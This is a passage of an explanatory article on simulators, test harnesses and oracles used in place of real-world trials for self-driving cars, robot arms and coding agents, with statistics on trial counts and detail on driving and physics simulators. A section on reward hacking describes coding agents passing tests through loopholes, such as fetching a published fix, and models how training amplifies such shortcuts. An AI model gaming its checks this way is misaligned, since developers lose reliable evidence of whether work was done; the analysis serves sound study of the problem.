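# Simulators and test harnesses as substitutes for real-world feedback

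## Why some fields learn and test in a substitute for the real world

A simulator is a program that computes how the world would respond to a system's actions. A test harness is software that runs a system on set tasks in a prepared environment and reports whether it succeeded. Developers of learning systems use both in place of real-world trials, most heavily for self-driving cars, robots that handle objects, and coding agents, which are language models that read and edit software by issuing commands. Real-world trials would give more accurate results in all three fields, but they are slow or expensive, and on the road they can kill people.

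Engineers relied on substitutes long before machine learning. Car makers test curtain airbags by inflating them at a range of temperatures and by crashing cars in a laboratory. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, explains why such tests work for an airbag but not for a self-driving car. Engineers can define and recreate the conditions an airbag will meet, but conditions on public roads are too varied and unpredictable. A learning system also needs trials to become competent at all, long before anyone asks whether it is safe.

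### What feedback a policy needs

A policy is the trained rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. To improve a policy, developers need to know what it did, what happened next and whether the result was good. For a program that labels photographs, they can get all of this from a stored set of labelled pictures, because the program's answer to one picture doesn't affect the next. A driving policy's actions, however, change what it will see. If it brakes half a second later than the human driver did in a recording, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next.

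Engineers distinguish between open-loop and closed-loop tests. An open-loop test scores the policy on recorded observations, which do not react to what it does. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what it observes next. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses both kinds of simulation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares the open-loop kind to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the car. Open-loop tests are cheap to run and use real data. They can show that a policy's choices differ from a good driver's, but not whether the difference leads to a collision or whether the policy recovers from its own small errors.

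Computing what happens next is only part of the job. Some component must also decide whether the outcome counts as success, and testers call that component the oracle. In a coding harness the oracle is usually a suite of tests that a program must pass. In a robot simulator it may be a few lines that check whether the cup ended up on the shelf. Waymo has trained a separate AI model, the Critic, to detect undesirable driving both on the road and in simulation, from breaches of traffic law to uncomfortable braking. An oracle can err in two directions. A false pass is a wrong solution or an unsafe behaviour that it accepts, and a false fail is a correct solution or a safe behaviour that it rejects. (Code-testing papers write "false positive" for a false pass; some robotics papers use the same words for the opposite error.)

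Developers use a substitute both to train a policy and to test it before release. Training requires outcomes in bulk, often millions of them. It can tolerate a good deal of random error, because random errors tend to cancel out, but the policy learns any consistent errors. Testing requires far fewer runs, but the situations have to resemble the operating conditions (the roads, weather, objects, users or codebases the system is meant for) in roughly their true proportions, and the policy must not have trained on them. Developers may be tempted to use one substitute for both purposes because building a second is expensive, but the release score then partly measures how well the policy has adapted to the substitute.

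### Three fields and what stands in their way

In driving, the most informative events are rare and dangerous. Ordinary driving is plentiful but teaches little about emergencies. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, or about one every 92 million miles. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) gives Waymo's estimate that a person drives about 850,000 miles in a lifetime, so one death corresponds to more than a hundred lifetimes of driving. A developer who wants a policy to learn from a car cutting across three lanes of a freeway can't wait for enough cases to occur and can't responsibly stage them in real traffic.

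In robotics, even a common failure that is harmless in most laboratories, such as dropping a cup, is slow to study because each attempt takes time on a physical machine. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that laboratories can run few robots in parallel, that someone must carefully put the objects back before each new attempt, and that someone often has to record each outcome by hand. They note that most research studies report success rates from about 20 to 40 trials. A simulator resets instantly and can run as many copies of the scene as the available computers can handle.

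In software, the code under test is the real code and runs in seconds, but the test harness still substitutes for real-world evidence of whether a change was good. That depends on whether the project's maintainers accept the change, whether users find that it does what they wanted, and whether it survives months in production under loads and inputs that nobody tried beforehand. This evidence arrives far too late to train on. Tests give an immediate result but check less. The Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's Qwen language models, points out in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that the true intent behind a change may rest on offline discussions, a project's conventions or its maintainers' expectations, and that the written task description keeps only part of this. Expert human review captures more of that intent and resists gaming better than an automated judge does, but no laboratory can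 buy enough of it to score every attempt in a training run.

Because of these differences, each field should be suspicious of a different part of its substitute. A driving simulator has to invent situations and the reactions of other people. A robot simulator has to get the physics right where a finger touches an object. A coding harness runs the program faithfully, and its weakest part is the oracle, the check that decides whether the program's behavior is correct.

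### Four ways a substitute goes wrong

The reality gap is the difference between how well a policy performs in the substitute and how well it performs in the real world. Four kinds of error cause it, and each needs a different remedy.

Testers call it a coverage gap when situations or requirements arise in use that the tests never exercise. For example, a driving simulator may have no snow, a robot simulator may treat every object as rigid, or a test suite may never submit an empty file. Repeating the same tests does not close the gap, and the results do not reveal it because no test covers the missing situation. Developers usually learn of it from outside the substitute, through incident reports, deliberate search or people who know the setting.

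A simulator has wrong dynamics when it includes a situation but the situation unfolds incorrectly. This is a problem of fidelity, or how closely the simulator's response to an action matches the world's. Badithela and colleagues list the usual errors in robot simulators: lighting and surface textures that look different to the robot's cameras, inaccurate contact physics, and physical parameters such as friction that do not match the real ones. In driving, the behavior of other road users is often the hardest to reproduce. If a simulated driver always yields to a car that merges aggressively, then aggressive merging looks safe. A coding harness has this problem too, though less acutely, when its environment has a faster disk or a smaller database than the production system. Running the same actions in the substitute and the real environment and comparing the results can reveal dynamics errors.

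Verdicts can be wrong even when the simulated events are right. A collision check may pass a car that missed a pedestrian by ten centimetres. In software, *The Verification Horizon* describes tests that check functions unrelated to the stated task, and tests that require a particular typo in the output because the original programmer made it. The first kind can pass incorrect code, which reinforces incorrect behaviour in training. The second kind fails correct output, so training penalises correct behaviour. People can find such errors by reading a sample of outcomes and judging them without the oracle.

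The fourth kind of error comes from the learning itself. A flaw in the dynamics or the oracle may be harmless while few attempts touch it, but training makes whatever earns reward more frequent, including attempts that exploit the flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding agent makes an honest attempt 99% of the time and succeeds in 30% of those attempts. In the other 1%, it uses a shortcut that always passes the tests without solving the task. Its developers retrain it in rounds on passing attempts only, so each behaviour grows in proportion to its pass rate. If the honest attempts get no better, the shortcut's share rises from 1% to about 3%, 10%, 27% and then 56% after four rounds. An audit would find about 3 false passes in every 100 passes before training and about 81 after the fourth round, even though the harness has not changed.

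Reward hacking means earning the reward or passing the test without doing the intended task. *The Verification Horizon* treats it as a special case of the false pass in which the agent actively exploits a loophole, for instance by fetching the published fix from the internet. The Qwen Team calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective. That claim may be too strong, because how fast an error grows depends on how much more reward a shortcut earns than honest work and on whether the policy ever finds the shortcut, and developers can influence both. Whether or not reward hacking is inevitable, an error rate measured before training does not carry over to the trained policy.

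### How many real trials would be enough

Given all these errors, testing in the world looks like the obvious alternative, and the arithmetic shows how far it goes. Suppose a system fails with the same probability F on every trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing n trials without a failure is then (1 − F)ⁿ. After n clean trials, a tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, every failure rate high enough to make such a record less than 5% likely. The boundary lies where (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

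n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F).

The numerator is almost exactly −3, and for small F the denominator is close to −F. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After a hundred trials without a failure, we can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is at most about 3%.

Kalra and Paddock applied this formula with one mile as one trial. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, about 275 million, without a death to show that it causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo's, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009.

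The requirement of 275 million miles assumes that no one is killed. One death raises it to roughly 435 million miles, and two deaths to about 580 million. Even a fleet that killed people at one fifth of the human rate would average 0.6 deaths over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 55% chance of completing them without a death.

Kalra and Paddock also asked two harder questions: how many miles it takes to measure a rate to within 20%, and how many it takes to show that a fleet is better than human drivers if its true rate is 20% below theirs. The table gives their answers at 95% confidence and, for the second question, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The last column shows each rate multiplied by 271.3 million miles, the distance Waymo reports having driven without a human driver through June 2026.

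| Outcome and US rate per 100 million miles (2013) | Miles without any such event, to show the rate is no higher | Miles to measure the rate to within 20% | Miles to show a rate 20% lower | Events expected in 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion | 3 |
| Reported injuries, 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million | 209 |
| Reported crashes, 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million | 515 |

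Waymo's mileage exceeds every figure in the rows for injuries and crashes. It is enough to conclude that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on comparable streets, 0.67 per million miles against 3.77. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few for a strong comparison regardless of Waymo's own number. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it says it has too few miles. It counts them in a category of "serious injury or worse", where the human benchmark is high enough for a large difference to show.

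The national rate is a rough benchmark. It covers people killed on all American roads, while Waymo counts crashed vehicles on surface streets in five cities. Waymo advises against using a national average because crash rates vary so much from place to place. None of the five cities gets appreciable snow, so no number of miles driven there can show how the cars would perform in a Minnesota winter.

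Waymo alone can now cover a distance that looked like more than a decade's work in 2016, so part of the RAND argument is out of date, but its central point still holds. Kalra and Paddock asked whether test-driving could demonstrate safety before release, and most of Waymo's driverless miles come from a service that was already carrying passengers. The decision to put the first empty car on the road had to rest on other evidence. Kalra and Paddock named virtual testing and simulation among the methods that would have to supply it, and statisticians have since found ways to estimate rare failures with fewer runs.

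In robotics, failures are common enough to count, but trials are scarce. A policy that succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts has an observed success rate of 80%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. A rival policy with 18 successes has an interval of about 68% to 99%, so the two results do not show which policy is better. Even 20 successes out of 20 are consistent with a failure rate of almost 14%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side of 80% takes about 250 trials. At five minutes each, that is about 21 hours of attended robot time for one policy on one task.

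Simulation can supply as many trials as anyone likes. A billion simulated miles without a death put a very tight bound on the death rate inside the simulator, but not on the reality gap, because every mile shares the simulator's omissions and errors in physics. Badithela and colleagues likewise note that performance bounds for robots can be biased if they rest on simulation alone. These bounds also assume that trials are independent. Ten thousand slight variations on one junction amount to far fewer than ten thousand independent trials, and the same is true of a fleet's daily drives on the same streets.

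### Why a changed policy weakens the earlier count

The rule of three assumes that F is the same on every trial. Developers routinely break that assumption when they retrain learning systems to improve them. The failure rate of a new release equals the old rate, minus the failures that the update removed, plus the failures that it introduced. A long record with the old release puts an upper limit on the old rate, but it includes no trials of the behaviour that causes the new failures.

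Strictly speaking, the mileage count starts again from zero with each release. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a new count would take about 16 months to reach 275 million, with the whole fleet frozen on one release. No developer would freeze its software for that long, and doing so would cause harm if the update fixed a known hazard. Waymo therefore pools all its releases in its published crash rates. It argues that splitting the miles would reduce statistical power, and that research on earlier safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking, commonly pools different manufacturers' systems. The pooled rate is a sound description of the programme's record so far, weighted towards recent releases because mileage has grown. To judge whether the next release is safe, Waymo evaluates each candidate separately.

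In a December 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, headed *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher objected that the RAND calculation is too severe in starting from zero, because nobody puts a car on the road knowing only its mileage. The researcher and colleagues ask how much a driving record adds to the confidence that developers could already justify from their precautions in design and testing. On that view, an update that alters one manoeuvre need not cancel everything learnt about the others. The researcher still defended the strict calculation as a check on overconfidence. It assumes that nothing changes, so all the evidence is certainly relevant, and a claim that fails even under that assumption is plainly too optimistic.

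The objection is fair, but it makes simulators and test harnesses more important. If road miles only add to prior confidence, developers have to justify that confidence for each new release, and much of the justification comes from these substitutes. They can run the old and new releases through identical situations overnight and list every case in which the outcomes differ, which a fleet on public roads cannot do. A robot laboratory that retrains its policy every week has the same problem, with 20 trials instead of millions of miles. So does a software team whose coding agent changes with each new version of the underlying language model, months before production use has shown how well the previous one works.

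## Building a driving simulator

To compare an old and a new release in identical situations, developers first need a set of situations. The simulator must then compute what the car's sensors would record and how other road users would respond, and an oracle must judge the drive. An error at any of these steps can change the score, and developers can't tell from the score alone where the error is.

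### Where the scenes come from

The easiest source of scenes for a driving simulator is recorded driving logs. A fleet records the positions of the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around it, and the simulator replays the recording with the tested policy in place of the original driver. The replayed scenes show real streets and ordinary traffic in roughly true proportions, but they include few emergencies, because the fleet met few, and nothing from places where the fleet has not driven.

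Engineers can build the missing emergencies by hand. Bench2Drive, a public benchmark that runs in the open-source simulator CARLA, has 220 short routes with 44 interactive scenarios. In such a simulator, an engineer can make a pedestrian step into the road, then repeat the test with the pedestrian stepping out half a second later. But this work is slow. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, point out that 3D artists and engineers build most such platforms manually, which limits their realism and variety. A hand-built collection also includes only the hazards its builders thought of.

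Another option is to turn a logged drive into a three-dimensional scene and render it from positions the car never occupied. The usual technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered images match the recorded ones. Cao and colleagues used it to build NAVSIM v2, a benchmark for driving policies. They rendered views up to two metres to either side of the human driver's position, and each scene took one to two hours of computing.

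To check the reconstructed images, Cao and colleagues tested a planner that had trained only on real camera footage. On reconstructed views from the original positions, its accuracy at labelling roads, walkways and vehicles fell from 46.0 to 37.6 out of 100, but its planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. When they shifted the viewpoint away from the recorded path, the labelling score hardly changed (36.9), but the planning score dropped to 44.2. They conclude that the planner coped badly with being off its usual path and that rendering faults were not the main cause of the drop. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on one planner and could miss rendering faults that mislead planning without affecting the labels. They also discarded recordings with water droplets or flare on the lens, so the benchmark omits conditions that make real camera images harder to use.

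Reconstruction works only near the recorded route, because the cameras never captured surfaces that are visible only from farther away. Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model in February as a way past this limit. A world model is a neural network that learns to predict future observations from past observations and actions, so it can serve as a simulator. Waymo started from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses) in the format of its own sensors, alongside camera images.

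Engineers can control the Waymo World Model in three ways. They can supply different driving actions, for instance to check whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it yielded. They can edit the layout by moving road users, redrawing lanes or changing traffic lights. They can also use text prompts to change the weather and time of day or to create an entire scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded there. Long scenes are harder to keep stable and take more computation, so Waymo built a more efficient variant for them.

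The evidence for all this is thin. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluation. Waymo showed clips, which can establish that a scene looks plausible but not that the model correctly predicts how lidar pulses would bounce off falling snow or how long a car would take to stop on it. Waymo could compare generated data for everyday scenes with its logs, but it presumably has no log of an elephant, so the most useful scenes are also the hardest to check. A crash in a generated scene is a good reason to investigate the policy, but a safe drive through one is weak evidence that the policy would handle the same situation on a real road.

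### How much of the car to simulate

The simplest simulators give the policy a list of the surrounding road users, with their positions, sizes and speeds, and the policy decides where to go. nuPlan, a widely used planning simulator, works this way and also supplies an accurate map. Runs take little compute, but they leave out perception. A policy that stops for every pedestrian on the list may still fail to detect one at dusk. A policy that steers directly from camera images cannot run in such a simulator.

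A sensor-level simulator produces the camera images, and often the lidar data, that the car would receive. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes AlpaSim, which does this with neural rendering and lets the policy's actions determine the next images. Mistakes in perception can therefore affect the result, but so can mistakes in rendering, and engineers investigating a simulated crash have to work out which kind caused it. Sensor-level simulation usually leaves out the onboard computer, so the simulation can pause while the policy calculates. A real car travelling at 15 metres per second (34 miles per hour) moves 1.5 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second.

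To catch such delays, engineers connect the real onboard computer, and sometimes the real brake and steering units, to the simulator. This method, called hardware in the loop, exposes late decisions, lost messages and overloaded processors. The test cannot run faster than real time and each rig handles one drive at a time, so it suits a few thousand selected drives better than billions of miles. The contact between tyres and road is still simulated, as are the sensor signals unless the rig includes real sensors.

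### How other road users respond

In log replay, the other vehicles repeat their recorded motion and don't react to the tested car, a flaw that better graphics cannot fix. Suppose a recording shows a car travelling at 10 metres per second (22 miles per hour) with another 12 metres behind it at the same speed. In the simulation, the tested policy drives the front car and brakes at 4 m/s² where the recorded driver did not. After t seconds, the front car is ½ × 4 × t² = 2t² metres behind its recorded position. The follower keeps its recorded speed, so it hits the front car when 2t² = 12, at t = √6, or about 2.4 seconds. By then the front car has nearly stopped, so the relative speed at impact is almost 10 metres per second.

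An attentive driver would have avoided this collision. If the follower took one second to react and then braked equally hard, it would travel 10 metres farther than the tested car and stop 2 metres behind it. The simulator has produced a false fail, and a policy trained on many such results would learn not to brake when somebody is behind it. Testers can count only collisions where the tested car is at fault. That removes this false fail but may also excuse a policy that brakes hard for no reason.

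Replay also causes false passes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that changes lanes and narrowly cuts in front of another vehicle. In replay, the other vehicle follows its recorded path, so the manoeuvre looks safe. A real driver might brake suddenly or swerve and cause a new conflict.

The standard remedy is to let simulated road users react, most simply with a formula. The Intelligent Driver Model computes a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap is closing. Cao and colleagues used it for the traffic in NAVSIM v2. With this model, the follower in the example above would have braked, but such traffic is too orderly. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their vehicles keep strictly to the centre of the lane, and their pedestrians still follow the recording whatever the tested car does.

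Learned traffic models imitate recorded drivers. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) set up a public competition to compare them. It requires simulated road users to respond to whatever the tested car does, and it defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. Each entry starts from one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 continuations, each eight seconds long with ten updates a second (*UniMM*, 2025). The scorer estimates how probable the recorded continuation is, given the spread of the generated ones.

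We score a spread of behaviours because people in the same situation do different things. Suppose that 70% of drivers yield at a junction and that a fraction q of the simulated drivers do. The average log-likelihood of the recorded behaviour is 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is highest when q = 0.7. A model whose drivers always yield makes the best single guess every time but scores terribly, because it assigns zero probability to what the other 30% do.

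The challenge applies this idea to nine properties, which *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) lists in three groups. Four concern motion (speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration), three concern interaction (collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision), and two concern the map (leaving the road and distance to its edge). A weighted average gives a realism score between 0 and 1. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that collisions carry extra weight because they are safety-critical.

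*Multiverse Transformer* (2023) reports that the winner of the first challenge scored 0.5168. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* reports 0.653 on the 2024 edition for SUMO, a traffic simulator with hand-written rules. Such a large lead for simple rules probably reflects a change in the scoring more than better traffic, so scores from different editions are hard to compare. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports 0.68 for policies that learned only by driving among copies of themselves, and 0.725 for a version that used a little recorded data to stay closer to human driving. SMART-tiny, a model that learned from 52 days of human driving, scored highest at 0.755, but it had a worse collision rate and completed its drives less often.

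That last result is a reason for caution when choosing traffic for a safety test, because simulated drivers who crash more than people do will cause collisions that provide no evidence about the tested car. Simulated drivers that perform well on average in ordinary traffic may also behave unrealistically in an emergency. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, tested ADAPT, a leading learned model, in a scene where an oncoming vehicle crosses into the driver's lane. It matched human behaviour poorly. They suspect the causes are its simple training objective and the shortage of critical situations in its training data. Most models that learn from everyday driving share that shortage.

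### How the simulator judges a drive

Most oracles begin with collisions and traffic rules and then combine them with other measures. The first version of NAVSIM used this formula:

score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable surface. A serious violation of either sets the whole score to zero. The rest is a weighted average of time to collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP). With these weights, a car that stays still and hits nothing scores 7/12, or 0.58. Bench2Drive instead multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, so a car that stays still scores zero. Its penalty factor for hitting a pedestrian is 0.50, so a car that hits a pedestrian but finishes the route scores the same as one that drives half the route without an infraction. Such scores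 are useful for ranking research systems, but they should not be used to judge whether a car is safe.

Rules also need exceptions, because a driver may have to cross a centre line to pass a parked lorry. NAVSIM v2 therefore ignores a violation if the human driver in the recording committed it too. Cao and colleagues concede that this can hide real failures, because human drivers also break rules for bad reasons.

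Another problem with counting collisions is that some are unavoidable. If another car swerves across the centre line at the last moment, the crash is weak evidence about the tested policy. Waymo therefore also compares its cars with a model of a careful human driver. Its earlier model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Waymo (2022) reported that in reconstructions of real crashes, NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and removed 84% of the serious injury risk, compared with 75% and 93% for Waymo's own system. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) applied the same method to fatal collisions. It measures only the response once a conflict has begun, not the ability to stay out of one.

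In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor to NIEON called the Reference Driver, developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly models when a person would react, and the Reference Driver also models what the person would do next. Schumann and colleagues explain that, at each time step, the model estimates the other vehicle's distance and speed from the angle the vehicle fills in the driver's view and how fast that angle grows. It ignores growth below a threshold, so it detects braking later when the other car is far away. It then generates many possible paths for the other vehicle, favouring those that obey traffic norms until the vehicle starts to break them.

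The model next scores its current plan against a set of preferences, such as avoiding a collision, staying in lane, keeping its speed and not braking harshly. The worse the plan scores, the faster a running total of "surprise" rises. When the total reaches a threshold, the model samples a limited number of new plans and picks the best. Braking takes effect after a further 0.2 seconds, the time a driver needs to move a foot between pedals.

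Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model's settings by hand on two kinds of conflict, one in which a lead car brakes suddenly and one in which an oncoming car drifts across the centre line. They then tested the model, unchanged, on a third kind, in which a car turns right into the driver's path without yielding. The model's median reaction times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of those of human volunteers in a driving simulator, with 26 people in each of two variants. This is good evidence that the mechanism carries over to a new situation, at least when there is only one other vehicle and it does not respond to the driver.

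The model also reproduces human failures. In one version of the oncoming-car conflict, where neither side offers a clear escape, most volunteers crashed and the model crashed in 82.3% of its runs. When the researchers had it evaluate ten times as many plans, its crash rate fell to 51.6%. A computer doesn't have to move a foot and can compare far more plans than a frightened person, so matching the Reference Driver is a minimum standard, and a developer could reasonably demand more. Schumann and colleagues compared the model only with people, not with Waymo's cars. Waymo employees co-wrote the paper, and Waymo applies the model to its own product, but it has released the research code for non-commercial use, so academics can examine the benchmark.

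### How well open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving

Closed-loop tests are slow because each step depends on the one before. A full evaluation in CARLA takes hours per policy, and the same policy's score can vary by about five points in either direction between runs. Developers much prefer to score a single plan against a recording, and several benchmarks now fall between this method and a full simulation.

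| Benchmark | What the policy receives | Effect of its actions on what it receives next | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | Recorded sensor data | None: it makes one four-second plan | Follow the recording |
| NAVSIM v2 | Recorded images, then pre-rendered ones | Partial: the views nearest its planned endpoint count most | React by formula |
| nuPlan, closed loop | True object positions and a map | Full, ten times a second | React by formula |
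| Bench2Drive | Simulated sensor data from CARLA | Full | React |

The traditional open-loop measure is displacement error, the average distance between the planned path and the one the human drove, and it is close to useless for predicting closed-loop results. For seven published systems, Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and the closed-loop score, where −1 would be perfect prediction. The values in their table give −0.14, and with only seven systems neither figure is distinguishable from zero. UniAD, the system with the smallest error, had the second-worst closed-loop score. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a small network matched the best open-loop results of its day using only the car's speed and acceleration, with no view of the road.

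NAVSIM v1 does much better. It still scores a single plan, but for collisions and progress instead of closeness to the human path. Across eight systems, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between its scores and Bench2Drive's. With so few systems, the approximate 95% interval is wide, from 0.5 to 0.98, and the systems also differed in their sensors and training data. Progress alone predicted the closed-loop ranking fairly well (0.83). The collision measure predicted it only weakly (0.45), partly because nearly every system scored above 98 out of 100 on it.

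SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight systems and came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower Bench2Drive rank to its caution, which they think led to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because the scoring protocol they used reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. Excessive caution could still have left SafeDrive stuck in traffic, but the study is correlational, so it cannot establish whether caution lowered the rank. The choice of protocol also has a large effect on scores. Another system, Hydra-NeXt, scored 73.9 under this protocol and 65.9 under an older one that penalises slow driving.

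NAVSIM v2 adds a test of recovery. The policy first plans four seconds ahead from a real recording, then plans again from about a dozen reconstructed viewpoints around where the human driver ended up. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by a weighted average of the second-stage scores. A viewpoint's weight falls rapidly with its distance from where the policy's first plan ended, so a policy that drifts half a metre to the left is judged in the second stage mainly on how well it drives from there. Because all the images exist beforehand, the policy's plans can run in parallel. Each scene needs about 13, compared with 80 in nuPlan's closed loop.

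Cao and colleagues compared this method's scores with closed-loop scores from nuPlan for 83 planners. The method accounted for about 80% of the variation in the closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best single-stage version. The improvement is modest, and the comparison covered only eight seconds of driving. *NAVSIM* (2024) found that open-loop and closed-loop scores agreed better when the closed-loop runs were cut from 15 seconds to 4. Small errors have more time to grow in longer runs. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car that drives slightly too slowly, misses a green light, waits through the red and runs out of time.

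Open-loop scores are more reliable for comparing versions of one policy than for comparing different designs. Wang and colleagues cite research at Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular mathematical relationship within one family of models, but the relationship did not hold across families. A team can therefore use open-loop scores to discard weak versions of its own policy and run closed-loop tests only on the rest. Both correlation studies, however, measure how well one artificial test predicts another. Cao and colleagues state that they have not shown a correlation with how real vehicles perform on the road.

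## Building a robot simulator and training a policy in it

A robot arm usually works alone, so its simulator can leave out people's reactions, but it has to model contact accurately. Several of the most widely used robot simulators get part of this visibly wrong, even in cases that seem simple, such as predicting how a cup moves under a fingertip.

### What a physics engine computes

The core of a robot simulator is a physics engine, a program that advances the simulated world in small time steps. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) compares the methods these engines use, mostly with steps of one millisecond.

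Each step starts with how the robot would move if nothing touched it. For a robot whose joint positions form a list q, the engine solves

M(q) q̈ + b(q, q̇) = u

for the accelerations q̈. Here u is the list of motor torques, M describes how hard the joints are to accelerate in the current pose, and b collects gravity and the forces that arise from the motion itself. This part is quick. Le Lidec and colleagues put it at a few microseconds for a humanoid with 36 degrees of freedom.

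The engine then searches for surfaces that touch or overlap, and records where they meet and in which direction they push apart. From this it computes the contact forces, adds their effect to the accelerations and updates the state:

new velocity = old velocity + acceleration × Δt

new position = old position + new velocity × Δt

The contact forces are the difficult part. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) explains that real contact forces come from atoms that repel each other and from microscopic bumps that catch. Nobody can simulate these at the scale of a robot, so engines reproduce only the visible effects: solid objects don't pass through each other, and friction takes energy out of sliding.

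### Why contact, friction and soft objects are hard

The usual rule for friction is Coulomb's law. The friction force can be at most μ times the force pressing the surfaces together, where μ is the friction coefficient. Below that limit the surfaces stick. Once they slide, the force stays at the limit and opposes the motion.

Each possible contact point is either separated, sticking or sliding. The physics engine uses this state to compute the contact force, but the state depends on the velocity that the force produces. The points also affect one another, so their states must be solved together, and eight points have 3⁸, or 6,561, possible combinations. A tiny change in speed can switch a point from sticking to sliding and change the motion abruptly.

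No known method is guaranteed to solve the exact problem in general, so most engines solve an easier one. MuJoCo and Drake, two engines common in robotics research, use a version in which sliding objects rise slightly off the surface. Le Lidec and colleagues give the gap as the time step times μ times the sliding speed. With a time step of one millisecond, μ = 0.4 and a speed of one metre per second, the gap is 0.4 millimetres. MuJoCo and Drake also treat contacts as slightly soft, which guarantees a single answer but removes true static friction. In an example from Beker and colleagues, a pen held between two fingers slides slowly downward however hard the fingers press.

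PhysX, the engine behind Nvidia's Isaac simulators, simplifies friction differently, with a limit on the friction force that depends on the direction of sliding. When Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a cube sliding across a plane with this kind of friction, it veered off its straight path. Engines can also compute the right motion with the wrong forces, because many combinations of forces on a robot's feet will hold it still. A policy that reads force sensors could then train on readings that no real sensor would give.

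How much this matters depends on the task. Le Lidec and colleagues say that researchers still disagree about whether the lift-off error is prohibitive in robotics. Beker and colleagues recommend the fast approximations for trial-and-error learning, which can need billions of simulated steps, and the exact methods for grasping objects and turning them in the hand. Training a policy to grasp by trial and error requires both speed and accuracy, and no engine yet combines the best speed with the best accuracy.

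Soft objects add a different difficulty because their shape changes. Six numbers fix the position and orientation of a rigid cup, but to simulate a towel, the engine has to divide it into many small pieces that stretch, bend and touch one another. Developers must also supply the towel's stiffness and damping, which are harder to measure than the weight of a cup.

### Fitting the simulator to the robot

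Developers start by measuring what they can. They weigh the parts, and they can find a friction coefficient by tilting a surface until an object on it slides. The coefficient is the tangent of the angle at which the object starts to slide, so an object that slips at about 17 degrees has a coefficient of about 0.3.

Some parameters, such as friction inside a gearbox, are hard to measure directly. For these, developers record the robot's motion under a series of commands and replay the same commands in the simulator. They then search for the parameters ξ that make the two motions agree best:

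minimise over ξ: Σₜ ‖x_real(t) − x_sim(t; ξ)‖²

A simulator can closely fit recordings of the real robot even when its parameters are wrong. If developers double both the strength of a simulated motor and the inertia it has to move, the arm moves exactly as before, so they can't detect the mistake from a recording of free motion. But the simulated arm will push twice as hard against a wall. Developers therefore need recordings of the robot in contact with objects, using the forces it will use at work.

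A fit can also hide errors in the engine. In the simplest version of direction-dependent friction, the limit is 41% higher along the diagonals than along the main axes. If all the test slides run diagonally, the simulator will match the recordings well, but the fitted coefficient will be too low for every other direction.

### Training across a range of physics

Some uncertainty always remains, because floors differ and gearboxes wear. Domain randomization means training across many random settings of the simulator, so that the real world falls within the range seen. Developers choose a distribution p over the parameters ξ and look for the policy π with the highest average return:

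J(π) = E_{ξ∼p} [ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

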